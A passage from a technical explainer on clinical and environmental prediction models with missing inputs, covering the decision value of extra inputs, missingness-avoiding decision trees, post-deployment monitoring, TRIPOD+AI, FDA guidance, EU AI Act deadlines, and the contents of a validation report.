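In the river example, the gauge reading reduces the half-width of 90% intervals from 3.10 to 1.64, a gain of 1.46. Adding rainfall when the gauge is working gives a gain of only 0.46. The builder can compare the gain, either on average or for a particular type of case, with the minimum that would justify the cost. Blood tests, for example, may help more in older patients than in young ones.

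Subtracting the half-widths of two conformal intervals is a poor basis for a statistical test of the gain, because errors in the fitted models distort the difference. In one simulation with 16,000 cases and a true gain exactly equal to the minimum, this method led to the false conclusion that the gain was large enough 22% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A correction by Zhang and colleagues reduced the rate to 5.1%.

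A narrower interval is useful only if it can change what someone does. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes an older approach, dating from at least 1980, that values an input by its effect on decisions:

value = average result of the best decision with the input − result of the best decision without it.

Suppose closing the road costs 1 and leaving it open in a flood costs 10. When rainfall is 1 and the gauge is down, the chance of a flood is 17%. Leaving the road open would cost 1.7 on average, so the operator closes it at a cost of 1. With a gauge reading, the operator could often leave it open safely, and the average cost would fall to about 0.49, so the reading is worth about 0.51. The reading narrows the interval by 1.46 whether rainfall is −1, 1 or 3, but at −1 or 3 it is worth less than 0.01 because the decision is almost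 always the same with or without it.

Incomplete training data also provide little evidence about combinations of inputs, which is a problem for programs that choose several inputs in sequence. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) points out that a training case can follow a sequence of t inputs only if all t are recorded. If each input is missing at random with probability p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^t. With 70% missing, only 2.7% of cases can follow a sequence of three inputs.

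### Models that seldom need the missing value

Another option is to choose a model that rarely uses inputs when they are missing. In *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025), *missingness reliance* is the share of cases in which the model needs at least one missing value to compute its prediction. Training then minimises

average loss + α × missingness reliance,

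where a larger α puts more emphasis on avoiding gaps.

Decision trees suit this approach because each case uses only the inputs on its own path. In one example, an ordinary tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment began with a brain scan that 77% of patients lacked. Another tree began with a cognitive test and used the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had been scanned. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree, and it never needed a missing value.

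The table compares the AUC and missingness reliance of three models. The last column shows a version of boosted trees trained to avoid missing values.

| Prediction | XGBoost | NeuMiss | Missingness-avoiding trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dementia diagnosis | 0.790, 60.9% | 0.764, 67.0% | 0.785, 1.6% |
| Credit risk | 0.784, 69.3% | 0.790, 75.4% | 0.756, 5.9% |
| Life expectancy | 0.982, 56.1% | 0.986, 84.1% | 0.959, 16.5% |
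| High blood pressure | 0.848, 95.7% | 0.855, 100% | 0.832, 0.3% |

Missingness reliance fell by an average of 64 percentage points compared with XGBoost, and the AUC fell by up to 0.028. Some loss was expected because the researchers chose the model with the lowest reliance among those whose AUC was at least 95% of the best.

This works well when an input is reliably present in the cases that need it. If gaps are completely random, a model can rely on an input less only by using it less. For a river gauge that is down half the time at random, avoiding all reliance would mean ignoring the gauge even when it works, which would raise the average squared error from 2.28 to 3.56. The approach can also fail after a missingness shift, for example if a hospital stops scanning every patient with a low score. As a fallback, Stempfle and colleagues suggest that a tree stop when its next step needs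 a missing value and return the prediction for the cases that reached that point. They leave open whether the method extends to other models, such as neural networks.

### Monitoring after deployment

No single measure can detect every fault after deployment, and the ones available immediately don't measure accuracy.

| What to monitor | When it is available | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
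|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rate of each input | Immediately | A dead sensor | A sensor stuck at one plausible value |
| Share of each mask | Immediately | Two inputs that begin to fail together | Outages as frequent as before but now caused by floods |
| Coverage of the intervals, by mask | When outcomes arrive | Intervals that have become too narrow | Intervals that are valid but too wide to use |
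| Prediction error, by mask | When outcomes arrive | A change in how the inputs relate to the outcome | Errors in cases whose outcomes nobody records |

The delay can be long. A hospital that predicts deaths within a year must wait the full year to confirm which patients survived. The outcome may also depend on the prediction. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient who then survives, the warning will look like a false alarm even if it was correct.

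The builder should set the alarm limits in advance, allowing for chance variation. Suppose intervals should cover 90% of outcomes, and an alarm sounds if 17 or more of the latest 100 outcomes fall outside their intervals. If coverage is still 90%, about 2% of checks will raise a false alarm, or about one a year with weekly checks on separate sets of outcomes. If coverage has fallen to 80%, each check has an 81% chance of detecting the fall. For a mask that occurs in 1% of cases, collecting 100 outcomes takes about 10,000 cases, so a fault affecting that mask can go undetected for a long time.

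### Reporting standards and law

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it state how much data is missing, how they handled it, why they left out any data, and how they chose the sample size. They also explain how users should deal with poor or unavailable inputs. As a reporting standard, it sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require results for each mask.

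In the United States, the main Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document on the subject is still a non-binding draft, marked as not for implementation. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should document about AI-enabled devices and how they should manage risk over a device's whole life, including monitoring after deployment. Finalising the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The director of the FDA's device centre has said that developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them, according to MedTech Dive.

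FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on planned changes. A manufacturer can seek authorisation in advance by submitting a plan that describes future modifications, how it will test them and what their effects might be. These could include retraining a model after a hospital changes its testing habits.

The EU AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way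 to achieve this. Neither article sets a numerical limit on missing data.

These requirements do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Annex III includes safety components used in managing road traffic, so a river-forecasting model used to close roads might fall under the earlier date.

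### What a validation report must contain

A reader needs the following to judge whether a model is fit for a particular use:

- the permitted use, including sites, masks and the longest acceptable gap;
- the missing rates at development, validation and deployment, with their causes;
- how the builder split the data, and how the program fills gaps in testing and in use;
- for each mask, the error, a baseline, a confidence interval, and the numbers of cases and separate outages;
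- a list of expected masks, sites and periods with no test cases;
- the coverage and length of prediction intervals for each mask;
- the share of outcomes that nobody recorded, with bounds on the score;
- the results of stress tests and OOD alarms, including false alarms;
- the share of cases the model refuses, what happens to them, and the fallback's own test results;
- the assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as MAR;
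- the monitoring plan, with alarm limits and the person who must act on them.
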